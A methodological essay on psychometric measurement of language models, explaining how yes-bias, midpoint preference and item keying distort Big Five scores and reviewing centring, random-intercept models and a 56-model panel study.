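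Using token probabilities makes repeated sampling unnecessary. If p1 to p5 are the probabilities of answering 1 to 5, the tree's probability of choosing the agreeing side is (p4 + p5) / (1 − p3). This removes the sampling noise but doesn't show whether the item or the model is responsible for the result. Token probabilities also depend heavily on the answer format.

For a small study, it is simpler to record which side of the midpoint each answer falls on separately from how far it is from the midpoint. A model that answers 4 to every admirable statement and 2 to every shameful one has an average score of 4 after reverse-scoring, while a model that answers 5 and 1 has an average of 5, but both give the flattering answer 100% of the time. Repeating the items with only "agree" and "disagree" as options forces a model that was choosing the midpoint to take a side.

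### Few endpoints and many midpoints in the Lithuanian audits

Both Lithuanian audits, in which models answered a work survey as particular employees, measured endpoint and midpoint use. The table gives the October figures and those calculated for a respondent that chooses at random. Seventeen of the survey's 68 items have seven options and the rest have five.

| | Endpoint share | Midpoint share |
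|---|---|---|
| People | 0.270 | 0.21 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.024 | 0.33 |
| GPT-6 Luna (text version) | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Median of 47 text models | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Random choice | 0.37 | 0.19 |

People chose an endpoint about nine times as often as the median text model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that every model used the midpoint at least as often as people did, and that most used it clearly more often.

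All 37 models in the August audit also chose endpoints less often and midpoints more often than people did. Their endpoint shares were 12 to 27 percentage points lower, with an average gap of 22, and their midpoint shares were 5 to 29 points higher, with an average gap of 17. Across the items on a single sheet, the models' answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for people.

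Midpoint use and yes-bias varied independently. Nova 2 Lite and MiniMax M3 both chose the midpoint 29 points more often than people did. Nova 2 Lite had the strongest yes-bias of the 37 models, but MiniMax M3 leaned slightly the other way (−0.28 standard deviations). MiniMax M3 also ranked first for overall resemblance to people, so a high rank on that measure doesn't rule out a strong midpoint preference.

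The results don't fit the worry that models exaggerate mild leanings by choosing the ends of the scale. If models answered the same way about themselves, their trait scores would understate their leanings. But there is good reason to doubt that they would, because these models were guessing how strangers would answer.

A sensible guess about a stranger is usually moderate. In the October audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to the answers of 163 other employees and used it to predict each person's answers from the same eleven facts that the models received. They then scored how closely the answers matched the human distributions, where 1 is a perfect match. The regression scored 0.64 when they rounded each prediction to a single answer and 0.99 when they drew answers at random from its probabilities. The median text model scored 0.75. A regression has no response style, so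 giving one best guess per item can by itself produce answers with too little spread, and the models may have done something similar.

Rounding has the same effect on the decision models. By default, the audit calculates the average answer from a model's probabilities and rounds it, so a model that is evenly split between 1 and 5 gets a 3. The decision model Decider v1 27B has an endpoint share of 0.00 after rounding, although its average probabilities were close to the distribution of people's answers. Its low endpoint share probably reflects the rounding more than the model. Averaging a text model's answers over several runs before calculating the indices will create the same problem.

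Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest another possible cause, which they did not test: later stages of training may favour moderate answers. The eleven newest text models had a lower median endpoint share than the 36 older ones (0.02 compared with 0.04), but the difference could have been due to chance. The newer models' answers also varied less from one employee to the next. Their typical spread was 46% of the spread in people's answers, compared with 56% for the older models. This difference was significant on its own (p = 0.01) but not after correcting for the ten comparisons they made.

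Prompting didn't solve the problem either. The August prompt already told models not to give socially desirable answers. The researchers also tried explicitly telling models to avoid bias and showing them examples of real people's answer sheets, but report that neither closed the overall gap between models and people.

### A European survey without assigned roles

The best evidence here on models answering without a persona comes from *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026). They gave ten commercial models 53 questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, with no system prompt, and asked each question 20 times. They then compared each model's most common answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. The study measures agreement between models and social groups, and it doesn't publish endpoint or midpoint shares for the models. Neither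 it nor the Lithuanian audits therefore show how often models choose the endpoints or the midpoint when they describe their own personality.

Its measure of agreement still shows how midpoint answers can distort a result. For each question, Wightman and colleagues divide the distance between the model's answer and the person's by the number of options, and subtract the result from 1. On a five-point question, a model that answers 3 scores at least 0.6 with everyone, while one that answers 5 can score as low as 0.2. If people's answers are evenly spread over the five options, the model that answers 3 averages 0.76 and the one that answers 5 averages 0.60. A model can therefore appear closer to people just by choosing the midpoint.

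This may have affected the study's ranking of models. The main text says that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tend to answer at the midpoint, while the appendix names Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. Whichever version is correct, these three models have the highest agreement scores, between 0.703 and 0.745. Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows at 0.699, and the other six models score between 0.581 and 0.611.

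The appendix bases its claim on whether people whose answers are, on average, further from the midpoint agree less with a given model. They clearly did for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, as would be expected if those models gave midpoint answers. The researchers point out that a model answering at random would produce the same pattern. That is unlikely here, since Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions and Mistral Large did so on 66%.

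Wightman and colleagues worried that social groups might differ in their agreement with the models only because some groups answer more extremely than others. To test this, they added an artificial respondent that always answers at the centre of the scale. Any group that agrees with it more than average must give more moderate answers. The groups did differ in their agreement with this respondent, but not in a way that could explain the main findings. The researchers accept that a tendency towards extreme or moderate answers may account for part of the result for some groups.

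This check is easy to run, and a similar one would suit personality questionnaires. If an always-3 respondent comes out nearly as close to the human average as a real model does, the model's closeness is no evidence that it has a human-like personality. The check has two limits. People with strong opinions also answer far from the centre, so the differences between groups may not come from response style, as the study assumes they do. And 21 of the questions have six options, so their exact centre is 3.5, which no model or person could choose.

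Models may also choose the midpoint on opinion questions because developers often train them to avoid taking sides on controversial topics, a cause that doesn't apply to personality items. A model that answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 about European unification for this reason could still choose "Very Accurate" for "Sympathize with others' feelings". Its shares of endpoint and midpoint answers on a political survey are therefore a poor guide to how much a preference for endpoints or midpoints distorts its agreeableness score.

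## Separating answering habits from content

If a questionnaire has reverse-keyed items, two averages are enough to calculate both a model's trait score and its bias score. Finding out why models differ, or whether the items measure the intended traits, requires more respondents and stronger assumptions.

### Two scores from two averages

Let F be a respondent's average raw answer to the forward-keyed items and R its average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any flipping. With θ for the trait, b for the bias and m for the midpoint, the additive equation that Meyer and colleagues use gives, apart from noise,

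F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding the two removes the trait. Rearranging gives

trait score = m + (F − R) / 2

bias score = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose two models fill in the same five-point agreeableness scale, where m is 3:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average on forward-keyed items (F) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Average on reverse-keyed items (R) | 2.4 | 4.0 |
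| Trait score | 3 + 2.0/2 = 4.0 | 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 |
| Bias score | 6.8/2 − 3 = 0.4 | 8.4/2 − 3 = 1.2 |

Both models would score 4.4, or 1.4 points above the midpoint, on a form with only forward-keyed items. For Model A, 1.0 of those 1.4 points comes from the trait. For Model B, 1.2 of them come from agreeing with statements in general.

The agree bias from *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* equals F + R − 6, which is twice the bias score, so Model A's agree bias is 0.8 and Model B's is 2.4. A researcher can halve a published agree bias and compare it with a bias score, as long as both studies calculated their scores within each trait.

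The two formulas also work on scales without balanced keying, because they weight F and R equally however many items each contains. If Model B's scale had eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, the usual average over all ten would be 3.92, but the trait formula would still give 3.2. However, the random error in the trait score would be 25% larger than with five items of each kind.

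A less obvious assumption is that all the items are equally easy to agree with. "Insult people" is a harsh statement, and a respondent who is only slightly kind may reject it firmly. If its trait level is 3.5, the equation predicts an answer of 3.5 to the regular items and 2.5 to the reversed ones. If the reversed items are so harsh that it answers 1.5 to them instead, it gets a trait score of 4.0 and a bias score of −0.5, though it has no bias. Meyer and colleagues name item difficulty among the things a fuller model could include. When two respondents answer the same items, this distortion affects both about equally, so the difference between their scores is more trustworthy than either score alone. That is a good reason to report people's average bias score on the same items next to a model's.

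### Trait and bias in the differences between respondents

With answers from many respondents, a researcher can ask whether they differ mainly in the trait or mainly in the bias. Respondents high on the trait have a high F and a low R, while those with a strong yes-bias have a high F and a high R. The covariance of F and R shows which pattern is stronger:

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = σ²(b) − σ²(θ)

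Here σ²(b) is the variance of the bias across respondents and σ²(θ) is the variance of the trait. The covariance is negative when respondents differ more in the trait than in the bias, and positive when they differ more in the bias. It is clearly negative for people on Big Five questionnaires but positive for the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, as the next section describes.

If the trait and the bias are independent of each other, F and R both have the variance σ²(θ) + σ²(b), so their correlation is

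ρ = (σ²(b) − σ²(θ)) / (σ²(b) + σ²(θ))

and rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

bias share = σ²(b) / (σ²(θ) + σ²(b)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that none of the variance comes from bias, 0 means that half does, and 0.6 means that 80% does.

The formula for the bias share assumes that trait and bias are independent, but the sign of the covariance doesn't depend on this assumption, because the two terms that link trait and bias cancel out. If trait and bias are correlated in either direction, the formula overstates the share of whichever is larger. With a true bias share of 70% and a correlation of 0.8, for example, it gives 79%. A researcher can check for such a correlation by comparing the variances of F and R, which should be about equal without it. If the noise is the same in both averages, the variances differ by four times the covariance between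 trait and bias.

Noise has the opposite effect and pulls the share toward 50%. Take a group of respondents with a trait variance of 0.1, a bias variance of 0.4 and a noise variance of 1 for each answer. The true bias share is 80%, but the formula comes close to it only on long scales:

| Items of each keying | Expected correlation | Estimated bias share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 71% |
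| 24 | 0.55 | 78% |

Meyer and colleagues had at least 24 forward-keyed and 24 reverse-keyed items per trait, and they consider the effect negligible with that many. It would be serious for a ten-item questionnaire covering five traits.

Having fewer respondents also makes the estimate of the bias share less precise. With 56 respondents, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.75, which puts the bias share between 70% and 87%. With ten respondents, the same correlation is compatible with a bias share anywhere from 48% to 95%, a range too wide to determine whether trait or bias matters more.

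The share also concerns only differences between respondents, though it is easy to misread as a statement about each respondent's answers. If ten models all had an agreeableness of exactly 4.2 and differed only in how readily they agreed with statements, the bias share would be 100%, even though every model would be clearly agreeable. The share would likewise not detect a flattering tendency that all models had to the same degree. To find out whether models describe themselves favourably, a researcher needs to look at the trait scores and how far they lie from the midpoint.

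### When the answer scale runs out

The additive equation allows answers that the scale does not. A model with a true agreeableness of 4.5 and a bias of 1 should answer the forward-keyed items at 5.5 and the reverse-keyed ones at 2.5. Its forward-keyed answers stop at 5, so the estimates become

trait score = 3 + (5 − 2.5) / 2 = 4.25

bias score = (5 + 2.5) / 2 − 3 = 0.75

Because the scale cuts off half a point, each estimate is a quarter of a point too low. An equally large bias toward answering "no" causes the same kind of error at the bottom of the scale. The model's reverse-keyed answers should then be 0.5, but the scale stops at 1, so the trait score is 4.25 and the bias score is −0.75.

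This can happen even when F is well below 5. A forward-keyed average of 4.4 may come from seven 5s and three 3s, and the scale may have cut off any of those 5s. Reporting how many answers are at the ends of the scale therefore helps.

The scale also limits which combinations of trait and bias scores are possible. On a five-point scale, the trait score's distance from 3 plus the size of the bias score equals either F's distance from 3 or R's, whichever is larger, and neither distance can exceed 2. A model with a bias score of 1.2 must therefore have a trait score between 2.2 and 3.8. Because of this limit, strongly biased models will appear near the middle of the trait scale in a plot of many models, whatever their dispositions are.

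Stronger statements leave more room at the top of the scale, since even a very agreeable respondent may hesitate to give "I never lose patience with anyone" a 5. But the reversed items must then be about equally strong, or the difference in difficulty will distort both scores.

### Centring each respondent's answers

Centring means subtracting a respondent's average answer from each of its answers. The average must be calculated from pairs of items with opposite content, using the raw answers before the reverse-keyed ones are flipped. Rammstedt, in *Quality of survey responses*, gives the example of someone who averages 3.5 and answers 5 to one item, which makes the corrected answer 1.5.

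In the additive equation, the trait cancels out within each pair, so the average is m + b. Subtracting this average leaves θ − m for a forward-keyed answer and m − θ for a reverse-keyed one. If the items aren't balanced, the method also removes some of the trait. On a form with only forward-keyed items, each respondent's centred answers average zero, however kind or harsh the respondent is.

Centring doesn't change a trait score from a balanced scale, because subtracting the same amount from F and R leaves F − R unchanged. *Big Five Personality Traits Predict Successful Transitions From School to Vocational Education* relies on this when it uses the scores of a balanced ten-item questionnaire without further correction. Centring does change the correlations between individual items and the scores of any unbalanced scale in the questionnaire.

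The second use is tempting in language model research because many published scales contain few reversed items. Suppose Model B also averaged 4.4 on an all-forward honesty scale. If opposite pairs elsewhere in the questionnaire show a bias of 1.2, centring puts its honesty score 0.2 points above the midpoint. This correction assumes the model leans toward agreement equally on both sets of items. Meyer and colleagues report that models' biases are more stable within an inventory than between different kinds of instrument, so the pairs should at least come from the same questionnaire and the same prompt.

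Centring requires only one respondent because the correction uses only that respondent's answers. Its accuracy depends on the number of pairs. If the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the average is 0.32 points with five pairs and 0.18 with 16. With five pairs, a correction of 0.2 points for one respondent is mostly noise.

### How centring changed a conclusion about education

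Most of the early support for the Big Five came from students. When researchers gave the same questionnaires to broader samples, the five traits often did not appear, which raised the possibility that this description of personality suits only educated people.

Rammstedt examined this in two representative German surveys with 2,567 and 3,421 respondents. Both used the BFI-10, which has one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item for each trait. In a factor analysis, an item's loading indicates how closely it follows a factor and usually lies between −1 and 1. The two items of a pair should load strongly on the same factor with opposite signs. They showed this pattern among students and respondents with a university-entrance certificate or a degree, but not among people with less schooling.

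The agreeableness pair is a clear example. These are the loadings for respondents with at most a lower secondary certificate, on the factor most closely tied to being "generally trusting":

| Survey | Item | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003/04 | "is generally trusting" | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 2003/04 | "tends to find fault with others" | −0.20 | −0.83 |
| 2005/06 | "is generally trusting" | 0.81 | 0.90 |
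| 2005/06 | "tends to find fault with others" | 0.02 | −0.63 |

Before the correction, trusting others and finding fault with them looked like separate matters. Afterwards they looked like opposites, and so did the other pairs at all three levels of education. The correction was imperfect, because in the 2003/04 survey "has an active imagination" still loaded as strongly on the extraversion factor (0.54) as on its own factor.

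The covariance formula explains why yes-bias can break up a trait. The covariance between two opposite items is also σ²(b) − σ²(θ), while two items from unrelated traits have a covariance of σ²(b). If the trait and the noise each have a variance of 0.5, the correlations are:

| Variance of the bias | Opposite items on one trait | Items on unrelated traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | −0.07 | 0.29 |

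In the second row, unrelated items correlate more strongly than the two items that measure the same trait, so a factor analysis will group them wrongly. This happens only if people differ in how much they lean toward agreement, because a bias that everyone shared equally would leave the correlations unchanged. Rammstedt's finding that less-educated respondents agreed more on average is suggestive, but the explanation holds only if they also differed more among themselves in how readily they agreed. The success of centring is better evidence that they did.

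Centring itself pushes the correlations between items in a negative direction, because each respondent's ten centred answers must add up to zero. With ten items of pure noise, every pair would have a correlation of about −0.11. This affects all pairs equally, so it can't explain why the five intended pairs stood out.

The result also held for a longer questionnaire. Rammstedt used 16 opposite pairs from the 44-item Big Five Inventory with 1,427 German adults and measured how closely the factors matched the ideal pattern, counting 0.85 or more as a match. Almost all the values were below 0.85 before centring, more so among the less educated, and all of them reached it afterwards. In telephone interviews with 926 people, less-educated respondents again agreed more even though an interviewer read the items aloud, so difficulty with reading can't be the whole explanation.

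The correction was less successful outside Germany. Among 25,509 people in 18 countries, the factors fell short of the benchmark in 17 countries before centring and in eight after it. Rammstedt concludes that yes-bias seems to cause the blurred structure. That fits the German data well, but something else must be blurring the factors in those eight countries, such as translation problems or the limits of a ten-item questionnaire.

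*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found no clean five-factor pattern in any of the three language models it tested, and concluded that the test doesn't measure the same thing in models as in people. But it analysed the standardised answers without centring them, so a strong yes-bias that varied from one questionnaire to the next could have blurred the pattern, as it did among less-educated Germans. The paper's conclusion would be much better supported if the five factors were still missing after centring.

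### The random-intercept model

Factor analysis can also include the bias directly. An ordinary factor model gives each item one intercept, the average answer to it, and applies that intercept to every respondent. Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman argued in *Random intercept item factor analysis* (2006) that this assumption may be too restrictive. In their model, respondent j's answer to item i is

answer = μ(i) + ζ(j) + λ(i) × f(j) + noise

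Here μ(i) is the item's average, f(j) is the respondent's trait level, and λ(i) is the item's loading, which is negative for reverse-keyed items. The new term, ζ(j), moves all of a respondent's raw answers up or down by the same amount. The analysis estimates one more parameter than the ordinary model does, the variance of ζ across respondents.

Unlike the equation that Meyer and colleagues use, this one allows some items to be easier to agree with than others and some to be better indicators of the trait. It still assumes that the shift is the same on every item and unrelated to the trait. It also treats the shift as a deviation from the average respondent. If every model in a study shifted half a point toward agreement, the item averages would absorb that shift and the variance of ζ would be zero. The bias score detects a shared shift because it measures answers from the midpoint of the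 scale.

The model needs reverse-keyed items and many respondents. De la Fuente and Abad (2020), in *Comparing Methods for Modeling Acquiescence in Multidimensional Partially Balanced Scales*, tested it on simulated answers to questionnaires measuring two traits, with about two thirds of the items forward-keyed. The true loadings were between 0.5 and 0.7. The typical error in the estimates was 0.056 with 200 respondents, 0.038 with 500 and 0.030 with 1,000.

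De la Fuente and Abad also violated the assumption of an equal shift by making forward-keyed items more sensitive to yes-bias than reverse-keyed ones. At the largest difference they tried, the typical error rose from 0.016 to 0.104 in the yes-bias loadings, but only from 0.036 to 0.048 in the trait loadings. The model is therefore fairly safe for studying what the items measure, even when its description of the bias is wrong.

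Adding respondents did not make individual scores more accurate. The correlation between estimated and true trait scores was 0.92 at all three sample sizes. It rose from 0.89 with five items per trait to 0.95 with twelve, so a researcher who wants to know how agreeable one model is would do better to add items than respondents.

In *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021) tested the accuracy of individual scores more directly. They simulated balanced scales with four answer options and made 40% of the respondents answer some items inconsistently. In one version, these respondents agreed with items they should have disagreed with. The random-intercept model fit the data almost perfectly, while the fit of an ordinary one-factor model got worse as the inconsistency grew. Yet the two models' trait scores were equally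 accurate, correlating 0.95 on average with the uncontaminated scores.

On a balanced scale, a constant shift toward agreement already cancels out of the trait score, so the random intercept has little left to correct. The simulation also overwrote the yes-sayers' disagreeing answers instead of shifting all their answers by the same amount, and no model can recover the lost information.

Respondents who overlooked reversals were even harder to score accurately. When they misanswered every reverse-keyed item, which was half the questionnaire, the correlation between their estimated and uncontaminated scores was 0.19 with the ordinary model and 0.01 with the random intercept. Nieto and colleagues explain that such a respondent's answers don't show which half is right. These respondents' estimated yes-bias also rose with their true trait levels, so the bias estimate can contain part of the trait.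 The statistical models can't replace the tests for misread negations and unfamiliar words.

The random-intercept analysis can also fail to produce a full solution when the bias is small. On ten-item tests where the yes-sayers had changed only 10% of their answers, it produced one in 31% of the simulated samples.

An earlier simulation by Savalei and Falk, *Recovering Substantive Factor Loadings in the Presence of Acquiescence Bias*, compared centring, a yes-bias factor with equal loadings (equivalent to a random intercept), a more exploratory form of factor analysis, and no correction. The equal-loading factor did best overall. Centring worked well when its assumptions held strictly, and leaving the bias uncorrected did surprisingly little harm when the bias was weak. That last result is of limited use for studies of language models, where the bias is often strong.

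None of these methods deals with a preference for the endpoints or the midpoint, which is the purpose of the tree-based models.

### What repeated runs and personas can supply

Repeated answer sheets from one model can't take the place of the many respondents that factor analysis requires.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that, without personas, its models' answers varied too little from run to run for a factor analysis, even at higher temperature settings, which make a model's choices more random. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about whether a model in such a study is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each run draws a different member. If the model is one individual, differences between runs are measurement error, and a factor analysis of them reveals nothing about how traits are organised.

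Repeated runs reduce random variation in a single model's trait and bias scores, but not the error from its general tendency to rate high or low. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) measured both in *Machine individuality* by having ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness and morality, five times each. They split every rating into what the models agree on, each model's general tendency, its stable reaction to the particular word, and variation between runs. On average, agreement between the models accounted for 32.1% of the variance and stable reactions to particular words for 16.9%.

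A questionnaire presumably draws out similar reactions. A model may have a peculiar response to "Make people feel at ease" that has little to do with its agreeableness, and it will give that response every time. In the additive equation this counts as noise, but only more items can average it out. Suppose that such reactions have a variance of 0.5 and the variation between runs a variance of 0.1. On a balanced scale, the standard error of the trait score would be:

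| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 10 items, one run | 0.24 |
| 10 items, 100 runs | 0.22 |
| 60 items, one run | 0.10 |

Kriegmair and Wulff's method doesn't replace reverse-keyed items. A model that rates words as more moral than other models do may tend to choose high numbers, or it may judge the words more leniently. The method counts both as bias because the words have no reversed versions that would separate the two.

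Personas create a different difficulty. If a researcher tells a model to answer as a kind person, then as an average one and then as a harsh one, the answers will vary a lot in agreeableness, but only because the researcher asked for it. Below, one model plays three characters and leans a full point toward agreement each time:

| Persona | F | R | Trait score | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (2) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
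| Average (3) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Kind (4) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

F and R have a correlation of −1, so the bias share is zero, although the bias has shifted every answer by a point. A random-intercept model would not detect the bias either, because it is the same for all three personas. Only the bias scores show it. Likewise, in the Lithuanian audit, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers correlated negatively across roles in all 31 models, which shows that the models responded to the direction of the items, but any of them could still have had a constant yes-bias.

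Setting the first answer is another way to produce variation between answer sheets. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* fixed the answer to the first item at one of the five options, then asked the remaining 59 items in the same conversation. If a model tends to continue with the number it started with, this method makes the answer sheets differ in bias. A factor analysis would then mostly describe how the model's earlier answers affect its later ones.

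Meyer and colleagues avoided these problems by testing many different models and counting each as one respondent. But it is hard to find 200 models, the number of respondents in the smallest simulations, and models of different sizes from the same family may be too similar to count as fully independent. Giving each model the questionnaire several times doesn't enlarge the sample. If 56 models each completed it ten times, treating the 560 completed questionnaires as separate respondents would wrongly narrow the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.6 from 0.40–0.75 to 0.54–0.65.

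## What separation shows across many models

The correlation between F and R shows whether respondents differ more in the trait or in the bias. Meyer and colleagues calculated it for 56 models and about 21,000 people, and it had opposite signs in the two groups.

### Fifty-six models as respondents

The panel includes 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, nearly every model on the hosting site Hugging Face that met the study's criteria. The other ten are proprietary: three Claude models, three GPT-5.4 models, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. All 56 were trained to follow instructions. The proprietary models were tested in April and May 2026.

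Each model answered a 300-item IPIP inventory of the Big Five traits and a set of questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking. Counting each trait or subscale separately, these make up 29 instruments, ranging from scales with all items worded in the same direction to fully balanced ones. A system message told the model to act as a respondent and reply with only a valid answer. The researchers presented each item in a new conversation and took the model's most probable answer. For comparison, they used existing data from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

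These are the correlations between F and R for the five personality traits:

| Trait | 56 models | 51 models, without the constant ones | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Models that agree more with "I worry about things" also tend to agree more with "I keep my cool", whereas people who agree more with the first agree less with the second. When the bias share is calculated from the correlations, directional response bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people.

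Misread negations explain little of this. Many reverse-keyed items contain a negation, but keeping only those without one changed the models' correlations by between −0.03 and +0.08.

### Bigger models and proprietary models

Among the open-weight models, those with more parameters showed only slightly less bias. The correlations between parameter count and the size of the bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none was significant. With 46 models, though, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% interval of about −0.50 to 0.04, so a moderate decline with size is still possible.

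The proprietary models had smaller biases than the open-weight ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues still conclude that even the most capable models fall outside the human range, based on a comparison with the average person. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes noise.

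Noise exaggerates an individual's absolute bias. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point per answer, an unbiased person will appear to have a bias of about 0.10 points on a scale with 30 forward-keyed and 30 reverse-keyed items. But averaging thousands of people cancels the yeasayers against the naysayers, so the average shows less bias than most individuals have. Each model is a single respondent, and its odd reactions to particular items inflate its bias too. Comparing individual models with individual people is fairer, and on two of the five traits the proprietary models pass that comparison.

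### Why one-directional scales look so consistent

Researchers usually defend a questionnaire by showing that its items correlate with one another. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r, alpha equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Psychologists typically want an alpha of at least 0.7.

Yes-bias can produce a high alpha without any help from the trait. After reverse-scoring, two items with the same keying have a covariance of σ²(θ) + σ²(b), and two with opposite keying have one of σ²(θ) − σ²(b). If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the average over all pairs is

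σ²(θ) + σ²(b) × (k(1 − 2p)² − 1) / (k − 1)

The bias counts in full when no items are reversed, and its contribution is slightly negative on a balanced scale. The next table applies the formula to a 20-item scale, using hypothetical models and people. The models have a trait variance of 0.1, a bias variance of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.4. For the people, these variances are 0.2, 0.03 and 0.77. The bias share is 83% for the models and 13% for the people, close to the published shares.

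| Reverse-keyed items | Models: average correlation | Models: alpha | People: average correlation | People: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

The real instruments followed this pattern closely. On those with few or no reversed items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, and were more consistent than people's. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero and alpha to as low as −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' average inter-item correlation and at −0.41 with people's.

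The interval around the models' figure (−0.98 to −0.90) is probably too narrow, because 21 of the 29 instruments are parts of just five questionnaires. But the result is hard to attribute to how the researchers asked the questions. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 across ten variations of context, option order and answer format, including giving the models real people's earlier answers. Splitting the panel into smaller and larger models changed the correlation by at most 0.09. The proprietary models took part only in the main condition, so these checks cover only the open-weight models.

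A group of models that differ only in yes-bias would produce a high alpha on an all-forward scale, so a high alpha on such a scale is no evidence that the models differ in the trait.

### Making a profile by choosing items

The same bias lets a test designer decide what a model will look like. Take a model that leans a full point toward agreement and is exactly in the middle on every trait:

| Items on the form | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
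|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed for the first two traits, reverse-keyed for neuroticism | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Reverse-keyed for the first two traits, forward-keyed for neuroticism | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Equal numbers of both | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The model looks kind, diligent and calm on the first form and harsh, careless and anxious on the second. For a model that leans a point toward disagreement, the results in the first two rows are swapped. Some models in the panel leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement, so a one-sided form would make some look better and others worse.

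Meyer and colleagues measured this by scoring every model twice on 14 instruments, once from the forward-keyed items and once from the reverse-keyed ones. They put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated an average absolute bias for each respondent. This bias averaged 0.09 for people and ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 for models, with means of 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open-weight ones.

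These figures may not be directly comparable with other indices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bias score is the average of the two raw means minus 0.5, so it can't exceed 0.5, and a value of 0.99 must be a different quantity. It may be the gap between the two scores, which is twice the bias and has a maximum of 1, or a bias in raw points averaged over instruments with different answer scales.

The two possible readings of the scores differ by a factor of two. The models' mean on the personality instruments is 0.30. If that is a gap on the 0–1 scale, it corresponds to an agree bias of 1.2 on a five-point scale, which is nearer to the 1.5 of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than to GPT-4's 0.6. If it is a bias score in raw points, the agree bias is 0.6. The comparison is rough in either case, because the older index, unlike this one, lets leans in opposite directions cancel out. The choice of unit doesn't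 affect the ranking of the models as long as the study used the same unit throughout.

The mean was higher on the risk instruments, at 0.51. Meyer and colleagues suggest this may be because models saw more material about personality tests in training. Part of the difference may also come from one task, in which the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that chose the risky option for losses and the safe option for gains would appear to prefer one label.

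### What a bias share of 81–90% leaves open

The bias share is a ratio, so it can be high because the bias is large or because the trait hardly varies. Three imaginary groups show the difference:

| Group | Standard deviation of the trait | Standard deviation of the bias | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.20 | 14% |
| Models with a strong bias | 0.50 | 1.10 | 83% |
| Models that are nearly alike | 0.09 | 0.20 | 83% |

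The third group is no more biased than people are, but its members have very similar personalities. For the open-weight models, the large absolute biases show that the first explanation is at least partly right. The proprietary models may be closer to the third group. Their F and R also correlated positively, though more weakly, and their biases on some traits were about as large as people's. If their biases vary about as much as people's do, a correlation above zero means that their traits vary less than 40% as much as people's. This estimate is rough because it rests on only ten models.

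*Personality Without Persons?*, a critique of Big Five testing in language models, also found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in its scores. If the scoring left in any yes-bias, that 3% includes differences in yes-bias between models.

The five models that gave every item the same number can only add to the bias. Without them, the correlations in the first table still imply bias shares of 78–87%, so those five models don't drive the result. But dropping only the constant models is a lenient check, because a model that answers 4 to 295 items and 3 to the other five stays in. Removing the most biased models one by one and reporting how the correlation changes would be more convincing.

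Some of what the study counts as bias may also be misreading. A model with a trait level of 4 that overlooks every reversal answers 4 to both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, which gives it a trait score of 3 and a bias score of 1. If many models did this, real differences in their traits would appear as differences in bias. The check on negations rules out one cause, but models can also respond to an item's topic and miss its direction, as Microsoft-Decision-1 may have done. Small open-weight models seem most likely to do this, and the panel has many of them.

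Meyer and colleagues doubt that the later stages of training cause the bias, because training that rewards agreement should push all models toward yes, and some of these models lean toward yes and others toward no. This is evidence against one effect shared by all models, but later training could still be the cause, since different developers' methods could have different side effects. The study tested no base models (models before this later training), so it can't compare the same model before and after.

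For the question of flattery, the bias share's most important limitation is that it can't detect a lean shared by all the models. The study's title calls models' psychological profiles "largely a measurement artifact". That fairly describes the differences between these models, but a profile also includes how far a model's scores lie from the midpoint.

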